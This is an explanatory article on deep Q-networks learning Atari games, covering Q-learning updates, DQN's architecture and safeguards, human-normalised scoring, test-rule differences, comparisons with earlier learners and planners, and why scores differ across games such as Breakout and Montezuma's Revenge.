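# Deep Q-networks on Atari games: how scores scale across games and why some jump suddenly

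## What does a deep Q-network do, and what does an Atari score mean?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes screen images of a video game as input and outputs an estimate of the future reward for each action the player could take next. A program can play the game by taking the action with the highest estimate, and it plays better as the estimates become more accurate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a paper from DeepMind, introduced the method and reported results on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. A 2015 paper in *Nature* described a larger version that learned 49 games. Atari games became a standard test for learning programs.

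The 2015 agent scored more than ten times as much as a human tester in Breakout and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The meaning of these scores depends on what the network learns from and on the test rules, which vary from paper to paper more than one might expect.

### Breakout as a learning problem

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds points. The player loses a life when the paddle misses the ball.

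Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The program that plays the game is called the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which in Breakout includes the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, and the remaining bricks. An *action* is a joystick direction, a button press or both. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 4 valid actions for Breakout and 18 for Alien. The *reward* is the change in the game score since the previous step, so in Breakout it is zero most of the time. An *episode* is one play of the game from the opening screen to the loss of the last life, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

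The agent's aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible, with one qualification. Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so that the total to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

DQN uses γ = 0.99, so it multiplies a future reward's value by 0.99 for each decision until the reward arrives. The agent makes about 15 decisions per second of play. A reward 100 decisions away (just under seven seconds) therefore counts for 37% of its value, and one a minute away counts for about 0.01%.

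### One Q-learning update

Q(s, a) is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly from then on. An agent with a correct table of these Q-values could play perfectly by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which means that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the best action in the next state (on average, if chance plays a part).

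Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins published in 1989, turns that condition into a learning rule. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step it has a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, and from these it computes a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The loss is the squared gap between target and estimate, (y − Q(s, a))², and learning means changing the estimate so as to shrink the loss.

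Suppose the current estimate for moving left in some Breakout state is 2.0. The agent moves left, the ball hits a brick, and the reward is 1. In the new state, the estimates for the four actions are 2.4, 2.1, 3.0 and 2.7. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. The estimate was 1.97 below the target, so the squared error is about 3.88. If the estimates are stored in a table and the learning rule closes a tenth of the gap at each visit, the new value is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.97 = 2.197. If the game had ended on that step, there would be no next state, and the target would be the reward alone.

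Most of the target in this example comes from another estimate, the 3.0. This is how Q-learning passes information about a reward back to the moves that led to it. The state just before the reward gains value first, then the state before that, and so on. If the agent never reaches a reward, Q-learning has no reward information to pass back.

### From Q-learning to DQN

An Atari game has too many states for a table with a separate entry for each, so DQN replaces the table with a neural network whose weights, written θ, determine all the estimates. Each update changes the weights slightly to move Q(s, a; θ) toward the target, which also changes the estimates for similar screens. This makes a network useful, but it can also make learning unstable. Researchers had known since the 1990s that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with the estimates growing without limit, and as Mnih and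 colleagues recount, most of the field had turned to simpler linear methods. Much of DQN's design serves to keep the learning stable.

The Atari produces colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, 60 times a second. The program converts them to grey, shrinks them to 84 × 84, and stacks the last four into a single input for the network. It uses several images because a single one from Breakout, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

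The stack passes through three convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the sizes for the *Nature* version: 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 × 4, then 64 of 3 × 3, followed by a layer of 512 units, each connected to every output of the layer before. The network has roughly 1.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The last layer has one output per valid action, so one pass through the network gives every Q-value the agent needs to choose its next action.

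To choose an action, DQN follows what the field calls an ε-greedy rule. With probability ε (epsilon) the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimate. Training starts at ε = 1, which is pure random play, and ε falls in a straight line to 0.1 over the first million steps. These random moves are the agent's whole method of exploration. The emulator then repeats the chosen action for four frames before the agent chooses again, which saves computation. (In the 2013 paper Space Invaders was an exception, with three frames, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent that saw every fourth image.)

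The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a *replay memory* that holds the latest million steps. After every four steps, it draws 32 stored steps at random and updates the network's weights on them. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would learn from much the same data repeatedly. The agent's choices also affect which data it collects, which Mnih and colleagues illustrate with direction of movement. If the current estimates favour going left, the agent goes left, and its new data come mostly from the left side of the screen. Those data may shift the estimates to favour going right, and the new data then come from the right side. Drawing at random from a long memory averages over these swings. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), an account of the *Nature* paper for general readers, reports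 that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

A second safeguard concerns the target. Since the target depends on the network's own estimates, every update to the weights also moves the thing the network is trying to match. DQN therefore keeps two copies of the network, a setup that Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out clearly. One copy, with weights θ, chooses the actions and learns. The other, the *target network*, has older weights θ⁻ and serves only to compute targets. The loss becomes

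(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

and every 10,000 steps the program copies θ into θ⁻. Between copies the targets hold still.

The last ingredient is reward clipping. Atari games count points on very different scales. A good game of Pong ends at 21, while a good game of Crazy Climber runs past 100,000, so the same learning settings could hardly suit both with raw rewards. During training, DQN replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. As a result, the agent cannot distinguish a large reward from a small one. In Breakout, for example, the upper bricks are worth more points than the lower ones, but DQN receives +1 for each. The agent therefore learns to maximise the discounted sum of clipped rewards, whereas papers report the raw, undiscounted score. The two usually rise together, but this is not guaranteed.

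Even with these safeguards, the estimates come out too high because of the "max" in the target. When several actions have equal true values and the estimates contain random errors, the maximum tends to pick the action with the most positive error. For errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 over m actions, van Hasselt and colleagues show that the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.6 for the 4 actions of Breakout and about 0.89 for the 18 of Alien. They found overestimates in all 49 games they tested, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. Their fix, Double DQN, is a very small change. The learning network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value, so an error that makes an action look best is less likely to inflate its value as well.

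### The games and the training budget

Nearly all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Marc Bellemare and three co-authors described in 2013. It wraps an Atari emulator so that a program can send joystick inputs and receive the screen image and the score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain that Atari games make a good test because they vary enough that a method must be somewhat general to play them well, people find them challenging, and the companies that wrote them had no research agenda, so no experimenter could shape the tasks to suit a method.

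The *Nature* paper used 49 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues added eight more, and the resulting set of 57 became the usual one, though Machado and colleagues used 60. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch on each of the 49 games, so the network that plays Breakout cannot play Pong. All 49 networks have the same architecture and settings, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the size of the replay memory, so the claim to generality is about the learning method.

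Agents are usually trained on 200 million frames per game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or a little over 38 days, of continuous play. The human expert in the 2013 paper played each game for around two hours. Training took about a week on one graphics processor for van Hasselt and colleagues and, according to Nair and colleagues, 12 to 14 days for the original DQN. Some papers count decisions instead of frames. Each action lasts four frames, so the 50 million steps in the *Nature* paper are the same amount of play as the 200 million frames in later papers.

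### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different games have no common unit. The usual fix is to rescale each one so that random play sits at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In the *Nature* paper's results, reprinted by van Hasselt and colleagues, random play scores 1.7 on Breakout, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beats random play by 399.5 points and the human beats random play by 30.1, so DQN's normalised score is 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. On Montezuma's Revenge, random play and DQN both score 0 and the human scores 4,366.7, so DQN's normalised score is 0%.

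The denominator deserves as much attention as the numerator. In Boxing the human tester scored 4.3 and random play 0.1, a gap of only 4.2 points, so each extra point that an agent lands adds about 24 percentage points. DQN's 71.8 becomes 1,708%. But human baselines differ between papers. *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks* (2021) lists a human score of 12.1 for Boxing, and against that baseline the very same play is worth 598%. For Seaquest the 2013 paper gives a human score of 28,010, the *Nature* paper 20,182 and the 2021 table 42,054. DQN's 5,286 points in Seaquest are 26% of human level by the second of these and 12% by the third. (How good the human testers were is a question of its own.)

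The formula fails on Video Pinball in one of the standard tests, where random play scores 20,452 and the human 15,641. The denominator is negative, so a better agent would get a lower normalised score. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) and other papers divide by the absolute value of the gap instead. Better agents then get higher normalised scores, but 100% no longer means human level for that game.

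Papers summarise dozens of games in one number by reporting the mean or the median of the normalised scores. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games, and the median is the middle score when they are put in order. For example, DQN scored 1,327% on Breakout, 97% on the racing game Enduro and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. The mean of these three scores is 475% and the median is 97%. Over all 49 games, DQN's mean was 241% and its median was 93.5%. A few very high scores can raise the mean a lot, but the median doesn't depend on how far the best scores are above the middle or how far the worst are below it.

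### Test rules

The original ALE is deterministic. Every game begins in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always produce the same game. An agent could therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of inputs and replaying it without using the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program they call the Brute, which keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one so far, occasionally deviating at random to find a better one. After 50 million frames, it scored 6,909 on Asterix to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 on Space Invaders to DQN's 673.

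Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out. The *Nature* paper uses *no-op starts*, in which each test episode opens with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30, so that the agent takes over at slightly different moments. Nair and colleagues introduced *human starts*, in which the episode begins at one of 100 moments sampled from a human expert's game, and only points scored after the agent takes over count. Both methods vary the opening but leave the rest of the episode deterministic. Machado and colleagues note that no-ops make no difference in Freeway, and that an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot score the full 21 points.

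Their own proposal is *sticky actions*. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. A new action therefore takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and occasionally later still, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. The Brute's score dropped from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed little, going from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders, which is decent evidence that DQN responds to what is on the screen.

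The choice of rules can affect a score as much as the choice of agent. All the raw scores below are for DQN. The first two columns come from van Hasselt and colleagues' tables, and the third gives Machado and colleagues' scores after 200 million frames.

| Game | No-op starts, 5 minutes | Human starts, 30 minutes | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,011.7 | 124.5 | 2,866.8 |
| Beam Rider | 6,845.9 | 8,672.4 | 5,700.5 |
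| Freeway | 30.3 | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 5,286.0 | 2,793.9 | 1,485.7 |
| Space Invaders | 1,975.5 | 1,449.7 | 823.6 |

On Asterix, the same algorithm's scores range from 6,012 down to 125, which is lower than random play scores from the same starting points. Across the 49 games, switching from no-op starts to human starts cut DQN's median score from 93.5% to 47.5% and its mean from 241% to 122%.

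The third column reflects other rule differences besides sticky actions, which changed DQN's scores little in the direct comparison. The *Nature* team tested the network at intervals during training and reported the best version it found, so a lucky peak could raise the reported score. Machado and colleagues average the last 100 episodes of training over five separate runs, so an earlier peak doesn't count if the agent's scores then collapse. They also let a training episode run until the game is over, whereas the *Nature* team ended it at each lost life.

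Scores can also depend on the time limit. The *Nature* tests stopped each episode after 5 minutes. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) kept the no-op starts but allowed 30 minutes, and one of the tests in *Prioritized Experience Replay* allowed 139. An agent that has learned not to die can keep collecting points until the time runs out, so a longer limit can raise its score with no change in skill. To avoid confusion, some papers report each set of rules in its own table, as *Rainbow* (2017) does for human starts and no-op starts. A list of record scores that mixes different rules can show a jump in a year when only the test changed.

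## How well did programs play Atari before DQN, and how far did DQN raise the scores?

In 2012 the best learning programs averaged 5 or 6 points in Breakout, where random play earns 1 or 2. Less than three years later DQN averaged 401. Scores rose less in most other games, and in Montezuma's Revenge DQN scored less than a program from 2012. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from deep learning, because DQN also trained for longer than earlier programs and played under different rules.

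### Linear learners on hand-made features

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) lists a handful of early projects on Atari games, including one on a restricted version of Pitfall!, one on a restricted version of Frogger, and one on Pong and Frogger in its own simulator. None of these gives a score that can be compared with a later agent's. The paper itself supplied the first broad set of results, on 55 games. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five of the games and tested them on the other 50, which they had drawn at random from a longer list.

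The learners used Sarsa, which is closely related to Q-learning, but its target uses the next action the agent actually takes, including random moves, instead of the action with the highest estimated value. Each learner had a fixed list of *features* instead of a neural network. These were yes-or-no facts about the screen that the researchers had defined in advance. The estimate Q(s, a) was the sum of the learned weights for the features present. Training changed only the weights, so the choice of features limited how well a learner could play.

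The simplest list, Basic, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which of the console's 128 colours appear in each tile, which makes 28,672 features. A second list, BASS, cuts the palette to 8 colours and adds every pair of features. A pair can record green in one tile and red in another, which in Asterix could be the player's character and an object to collect. DISCO is meant to detect objects and track their positions and speeds. LSH compresses the whole screen with random projections, so that similar screens tend to share features. A fifth list uses the 1,024 bits of the console's memory instead of the screen, both singly and in pairs.

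Each learner trained for 5,000 episodes on a game and then played 500 more without learning, and the team averaged the results over 30 runs. On 40 of the 55 games, the learners beat three simple baselines: random play, one fixed action, and one fixed action with an occasional random move. The 15 games where they didn't include Freeway, in which the player walks a chicken across a busy road. The fixed action scored 21.0 there, or 22.5 with the occasional random move, while the best learner scored 19.1. BASS was most often the best learner. The agent that read the memory did no better than the agents that used the screen, which surprised the team because the memory holds the complete state of the game.

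Bellemare and colleagues also recorded scores for a beginner who had never played an Atari game. The best learning program beat the beginner in all five games where they report the comparison. On Seaquest, for example, the program scored 665 and the beginner 156, but the expert whom Mnih and colleagues recruited a year later scored 28,010. A researcher in 2012 could therefore have claimed better-than-human play on several games by using a beginner as the human baseline.

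Three of the same researchers soon improved on these results by adding *contingency awareness*, a learned estimate of which parts of the screen the player controls, to the Basic features. The scores, reprinted in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016), rose from 929 to 1,743 on Beam Rider and from 5.2 to 6.1 on Breakout, though the new agent trained for 10,000 episodes and the old ones for 5,000.

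### Evolved networks and planners

Before DQN, Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues had produced neural networks that played these games. They used *neuroevolution*, which doesn't need Q-values. The program plays a game with each of many candidate networks, keeps those that score highest, and varies them to make the next generation. It evolves a separate network for each game.

*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) says neuroevolution improved dramatically on the linear results, but the scores that Mnih and colleagues reprint for seven games only partly support this. With a hand-written detector that supplied the location and type of every object, the evolved networks scored 52 in Breakout and 19 in Pong, compared with 6 and −17 for the contingency-aware linear learner. When the networks received an eight-colour version of the screen instead,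 their scores fell to 4 and −16, so nearly all of the gain on these two games depended on the detector. On the racing game Enduro, both versions scored below the linear learner.

The evolved networks' scores also come from a single best episode, while the learners' scores are averages. The ALE was deterministic and an evolved network makes the same moves every time, so evolution could succeed by finding one sequence of moves that exploited a flaw in the game. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would survive small random changes.

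Planners reached far higher scores than any of these programs. The ALE can save and restore the state of a game, and a planner uses this to look ahead. From the current position, it tries a sequence of actions in the emulator, counts the points, restores the saved state and tries another sequence. After many trials, it returns to the real game, takes the first action of the most promising sequence, and searches again.

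A search cannot try every sequence of actions even one second ahead, because 18 actions at each of 60 frames give about 10⁷⁵ sequences. Bellemare and colleagues tested a breadth-first planner, which explores all short sequences before any longer one and reached only about a third of a second ahead. They also tested UCT, with 500 simulations per decision, each up to 300 frames (five seconds) deep. UCT spends more of its simulations on moves that have scored well so far, but gives a bonus to rarely tried moves so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre one.

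Together the two planners beat every learner and every baseline on 49 of the 55 games. UCT scored 364 in Breakout and a perfect 21 in Pong. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best learner scored 987. Both planners scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because even the deeper search found no points.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the learners' scores. A planner can test moves in a perfect copy of the game before choosing one, while a learner sees only the screen and can't undo its mistakes. A planner also keeps no skill from one game to the next and can't choose moves without the emulator, whereas a trained learner still has its weights. Planners took around 15 seconds to make each decision, which covered a twelfth of a second of play, so a five-minute game would last about 15 hours. Still, UCT's 364 points in Breakout show that the controls and the time limit allowed scores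 far above 5.

### DQN in 2013 and 2015

The 2013 DQN was smaller than the *Nature* version. Its network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 256 units. It trained for 10 million frames, and the algorithm as printed has no separate target network.

This agent's average score beat both kinds of linear learner on all seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. In Pong, for instance, DQN won almost every point, while the linear learners lost nearly all of them (20 against −17). In the abstract, they claim only six wins over all earlier methods, apparently because they also count neuroevolution, which scored 1,720 in its best episode of Space Invaders against 1,075 in DQN's best. DQN also outscored the human expert on Breakout (168 to 31), Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). On Q*bert it scored 1,952 to the expert's 18,900, and it was about as far behind on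 Space Invaders and further behind on Seaquest.

The 2015 *Nature* paper extended the test to 49 games. It reports that DQN beat the best earlier learning method on 43 of them and scored at least 75% of the human tester's level on 29. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) puts the total training at 9.8 billion frames, or about 5.2 years of play.

The paper itself set the 75% threshold for human-level play, and its headline result depends on that choice. Since DQN's median was below 100%, it scored below the human tester on at least 25 of the 49 games. In their announcement for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis instead emphasized DQN's generality, presenting it as the first general-purpose agent to learn a wide range of hard tasks end to end, with only raw pixels as input and actions as output.

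The table compares DQN's scores with those of earlier learners that used the screen. The scores for random play and the best linear learner come from Bellemare and colleagues, the contingency-aware scores from Liang and colleagues, who reprinted them, and DQN's scores from the *Nature* results with no-op starts.

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner, 2012 | Contingency-aware learner, 2012 | DQN, 2015 |
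|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288.1 | 987.3 | 1,332.0 | 6,011.7 |
| Beam Rider | 434.7 | 929.4 | 1,742.7 | 6,845.9 |
| Boxing | −1.5 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 71.8 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 401.2 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 10.7 | 259.0 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 156.1 | 250.1 | 267.9 | 1,975.5 |

DQN scored about 4 times as high as the contingency-aware learner in Beam Rider, 7 times as high in Space Invaders and 66 times as high in Breakout. Breakout is the example most people have seen, but its gain is far from typical. In Montezuma's Revenge, the record before DQN was 259, and DQN did not beat it.

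The linear learners and DQN also played under different rules. The linear learners of Bellemare and colleagues chose among all 18 actions every five frames, while DQN chose every four frames from a shorter list that left out actions with no effect in that game. This was an early case of the large differences in ALE test methods that Machado and colleagues later criticized. Such details seem unlikely to have raised a score from 6 to 401, but they might account for some of the smaller gaps.

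The trend before DQN is also very short. Both sets of linear results date from 2012, and Bellemare and colleagues knew of no other method tested on a large set of games. Mnih and colleagues cite one further improvement, also from 2012, which used more features. The only real candidate for an earlier point is Yavar Naddaf's 2010 master's thesis, which introduced BASS, DISCO and the memory features. For most games, then, the record before DQN is two or three scores from a single year. Breakout's scores of 5.2 and 6.1, for example, are a very weak basis for estimating what the score would have been in 2015 without DQN, and any claim that DQN broke the trend depends on such an estimate.

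### How much of the jump was due to deep learning?

DQN differed from the linear learners in more than network depth. Liang and colleagues identified three properties that DQN's designers had built into it before training began, and tried to give them to a linear learner.

One is position invariance, meaning that DQN's sliding filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs on the screen. A BASS feature is tied to two particular tiles, so the learner has to learn the value of a ball just above the paddle separately for the left and right of the screen. Liang and colleagues therefore defined features that record only the offset between two colours, such as yellow three tiles below red, anywhere on the screen. This gave 6.9 million features. After the same 5,000 training episodes as the learners of 2012, the new learner beat all four of the older screen-based feature sets on 41 of 53 games.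 In Pong, the older learners lost almost every point, while the new one won by about 20 to 15.

To match DQN's ability to detect motion, the team added offsets between the current screen and the screen five frames earlier, and the average score rose on 40 of 49 games. DQN's small filters are also good at picking out the clumps of pixels that make up objects in old video games, so the team grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into "blobs" and computed the offsets between blobs instead of between coloured tiles. The finished set, Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur. It beat both of the team's earlier sets on 29 of the 49 games.

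The comparison with DQN used 200 million frames and no-op starts, with 24 runs of Blob-PROST on each game. Blob-PROST's median run outscored DQN on 21 of the 49 games, and its best run did so on 32. The median run reached 75% of human level on 20 games and the best run on 34. DQN reached that level on 29.

The best-run figures make Blob-PROST look better than it is, because the highest of 24 runs includes a good deal of luck and the *Nature* paper reports only one run per game. DQN is ahead when compared with Blob-PROST's middle run, which is fairer. But DQN's scores also benefit from some selection, since each comes from the best of about 50 versions saved during training, while Liang and colleagues used the weights at the end. In Up 'n Down, many of their runs improved steadily and then collapsed, so most of them had at some point played much better than the reported average. The gap of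 29 games to 20 therefore probably overstates DQN's lead somewhat. Liang and colleagues judged Blob-PROST competitive with DQN but likely slightly worse overall.

They also objected that a single run per game might not represent what DQN usually achieves. Later work has largely answered this objection. Daley and Amato wrote a faster version of DQN and report that it matched the original's performance on a large majority of the games.

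Deep learning's contribution varied by game, so the average scores for single games are more informative than the counts. Blob-PROST scored 89 in Boxing and 778 in Montezuma's Revenge, both above DQN. In Asterix it scored 4,401, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between the best linear learner of 2012 and DQN, and the team's version without blobs scored 8,929, well above DQN's 6,012. In Breakout, the most famous example, Blob-PROST averaged 47 and closed only about a tenth of the gap, so deep learning contributed most of the improvement there.

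Longer training explains some of the rise as well. Liang and colleagues ran their simplest offset features under both training budgets, and the move from 5,000 episodes to 200 million frames took Asterix from 4,079 to 8,194 and Q*bert from 1,100 to 3,648. Breakout fell from 13.5 to 7.1 over the same change. (The test rules changed along with the budget, so this is a rough guide. The team thinks the random starts hurt Enduro, which fell from 241 to 35.)

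Blob-PROST shows that a program could reach scores like DQN's on many games without learning its own features. It is weaker evidence that the field would have reached those scores without DQN, because Liang and colleagues designed their features after DQN had succeeded and took the ideas for them from its structure. Their features also benefited from the console's palette. Mnih and colleagues had pointed out, about the earlier linear learners, that many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so a list of colours comes close to a list of objects. DQN worked from grey images and had to learn to pick out the objects. A method that learns its features should carry over more easily to images where colour is a poor guide, but counting the Atari games a method does well on can't measure that advantage.

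Blob-PROST needed much less computation, though. On the same ordinary processor, it made 56 to 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, while DQN made about 5.

In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (2014), Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues kept the deep network but trained it on games played by a UCT planner instead of with Q-learning. The planner played slowly, with full use of the emulator. The trained networks played in real time from the screen alone, and they outperformed the 2013 DQN. Convolutional networks could therefore represent better play than Q-learning had found from the rewards, which suggests that much of what the 2013 agent lacked was good experience to learn from. However, the method needs an emulator that can save and restore states throughout training, and the networks can learn only from play the planner can find.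 UCT scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, so it provided no successful play to learn from in that game.

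## Why does the same agent far exceed humans on some games and fail on others?

On the 49 games tested in 2015, DQN's scores ranged from 2,539% of human level in Video Pinball to 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. The network design and settings were the same for every game, so most of the variation must come from how well each game suits DQN's way of learning. How often random moves earn points seems to matter most, but DQN can also fail for other reasons.

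### The spread over 49 games

Daley and Amato reprint the *Nature* scores for all 49 games. The table shows four games each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,538.6% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707.1% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327.2% |
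| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 57,997 | 598.1% |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,925 | 5,947 | 100.9% |
| Enduro | 0 | 309.6 | 301.8 | 97.5% |
| Fishing Derby | −91.7 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 93.5% |
| Up 'n Down | 533.4 | 9,082 | 8,456 | 92.7% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,335 | 328.3 | 6.2% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 306.7 | 5.4% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0.0% |

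DQN's normalised score is above 200% on 14 games and below 20% on eight. Some of this spread comes from the human baseline. In Video Pinball, as in Boxing, the human tester barely beat random play (by 1,041 points), which inflates DQN's percentage. In Tennis, DQN scores 143% even though it loses on average (−2.5), because the tester lost by more (−8.9). In Double Dunk, the tester beat random play by only 3.1 points, so DQN's 16% amounts to half a point. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a DQN score of −350% on the same game with human starts.

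Scores also depend on luck and test rules. When Daley and Amato trained their faster version of DQN, the score on Krull went from 277% to 844%, on Star Gunner from 598% to 126%, and on Frostbite from 6% to 60%. Nair and colleagues list DQN's score on Assault as 246% with no-op starts and 685% with human starts, while its score on Alien drops from 43% to 7%. A percentage for a single game is therefore rough. But in Daley and Amato's runs, scores on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Gravitar and Asteroids all stayed below 10%, and scores on Breakout and Boxing stayed above 1,000%.

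### Rewards that random play rarely reaches

DQN can't learn from rewards that its random moves never reach. In Breakout, random moves soon hit some bricks. But suppose a game gives no reward until the player makes one particular series of choices among 18 actions. Random play completes a series of five about once in 1.9 million attempts (18⁵). DQN makes 50 million decisions in training, so even if all of them were random, it would complete the series only about 26 times. A series of seven would probably never occur. The odds are better in real games, because many different series of moves usually lead to the same place, but each extra move still lowers them.

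Private Eye, in which a detective drives around a city looking for stolen goods, is a game of this kind. DQN averaged 1,788 points over 30 test games with a standard deviation of 5,473, so it must have scored high in a few games and very little in most. Daley and Amato's agent averaged 103. Montezuma's Revenge is even harder, because the agent must get past several ladders and a moving creature to score its first points.

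A trained agent can still do well in a game where random play scores 0. In Freeway, for example, DQN learned to score 30. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) compared DQN with A3C, a DeepMind method that trains a policy directly on experience from several copies of the game at once. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, DQN scored 30.6 in Freeway and A3C scored 0.0, even though both rely on chance to find new rewards. The gap is probably due to whether the agent happens to cross the road a few times early on, because it can then learn to do it again and the reward stops being rare, whereas without those first crossings it has nothing to learn from.

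### Late rewards and early penalties

In Skiing, the player steers down a slope through a series of gates. The score is the negative of the time taken, in hundredths of a second. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but only at the end of the run. Random play easily reaches this penalty because every completed run ends with it, so Bellemare and colleagues classify Skiing as easy to explore.

DQN's reported score on Skiing is −26,402, or about 264 seconds including penalties, and Skiing is listed among ten games in which DQN failed to beat random play by at least 50%. A likely reason is that the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. At DQN's discount rate, a penalty half a minute away counts for about 1% of its value. Reward clipping worsens the problem by shrinking the final penalty to −1, whether the skier missed one gate or all of them. The agent already receives −1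 at each step for elapsed time.

The space game Solaris also delays rewards, but in a different way. The player chooses a destination on a map of the galaxy, flies there and fights on a different screen, so a good choice on the map brings rewards only much later. A3C scored 2,157 in Solaris, and 2,176 with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The same bonus raised its Freeway score from 0 to 27, which suggests that something other than too little exploration holds agents back in Solaris.

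One possible reason DQN fails on some games is that its input leaves out information it needs. The input covers only about a quarter of a second of play, so during a battle in Solaris it doesn't include the map. Two situations can then produce the same input but require different moves. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that an Atari screen shows only part of the game's state, but add that in many games it shows enough to guide exploration.

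Pitfall! has the reverse problem, because penalties come before rewards. The player runs through a jungle looking for treasure, but rolling logs take away points almost immediately, and the nearest treasure is several screens away. An agent that moves at random hits many logs and finds almost no treasure, so its value estimates for running fall below zero, while its estimate for standing somewhere safe stays at zero. The greedy choice is then to stand still, so the agent never finds the treasure.

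The scores are consistent with this. In Pitfall!, A3C averaged −9, about what one would expect from a player who hardly moves, and DQN averaged −84. A player who stood still in a safe spot would have scored higher than both. With the bonus for unfamiliar screens, A3C fell to −156, presumably because it ran into more logs without reaching enough treasure to make up for the lost points.

### Sub-goals in Frostbite

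DQN can do poorly even when a game gives points steadily, as in Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each jump onto a white floe adds a piece and earns points. The floe then turns blue and adds nothing more until it becomes active again. When the igloo is complete, the player has to walk to it before time runs out. DQN scored 328 against the tester's 4,335.

Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, use the game to argue that DQN and people learn in different ways. The points for each floe give DQN ready-made sub-goals. Without them, it would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it received any reward for finishing the level. People can work out from the picture that the aim is to build an igloo and go inside. After watching about two minutes of expert play on video and practising for 15 to 20 minutes,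 two members of the team scored 7,810 and 6,710 in their last games. DQN had trained on about 38 days of play.

The argument about speed holds up better than the argument about DQN's final score. By the time Lake and colleagues wrote, variants with better replay and a different network layout had reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score in Frostbite with human starts. One of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours of play and 46% after 231. Daley and Amato's version, which keeps DQN's learning rule and network, reached 60% with no-op starts. They credit its improvement over DQN partly to playing several copies of the game at once, which gives it more varied experience. It seems that DQN's score of 6% was at least partly due to bad luck or poor exploration, and that a network of this kind can learn the game if it gets the right experience.

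### When all rewards look alike

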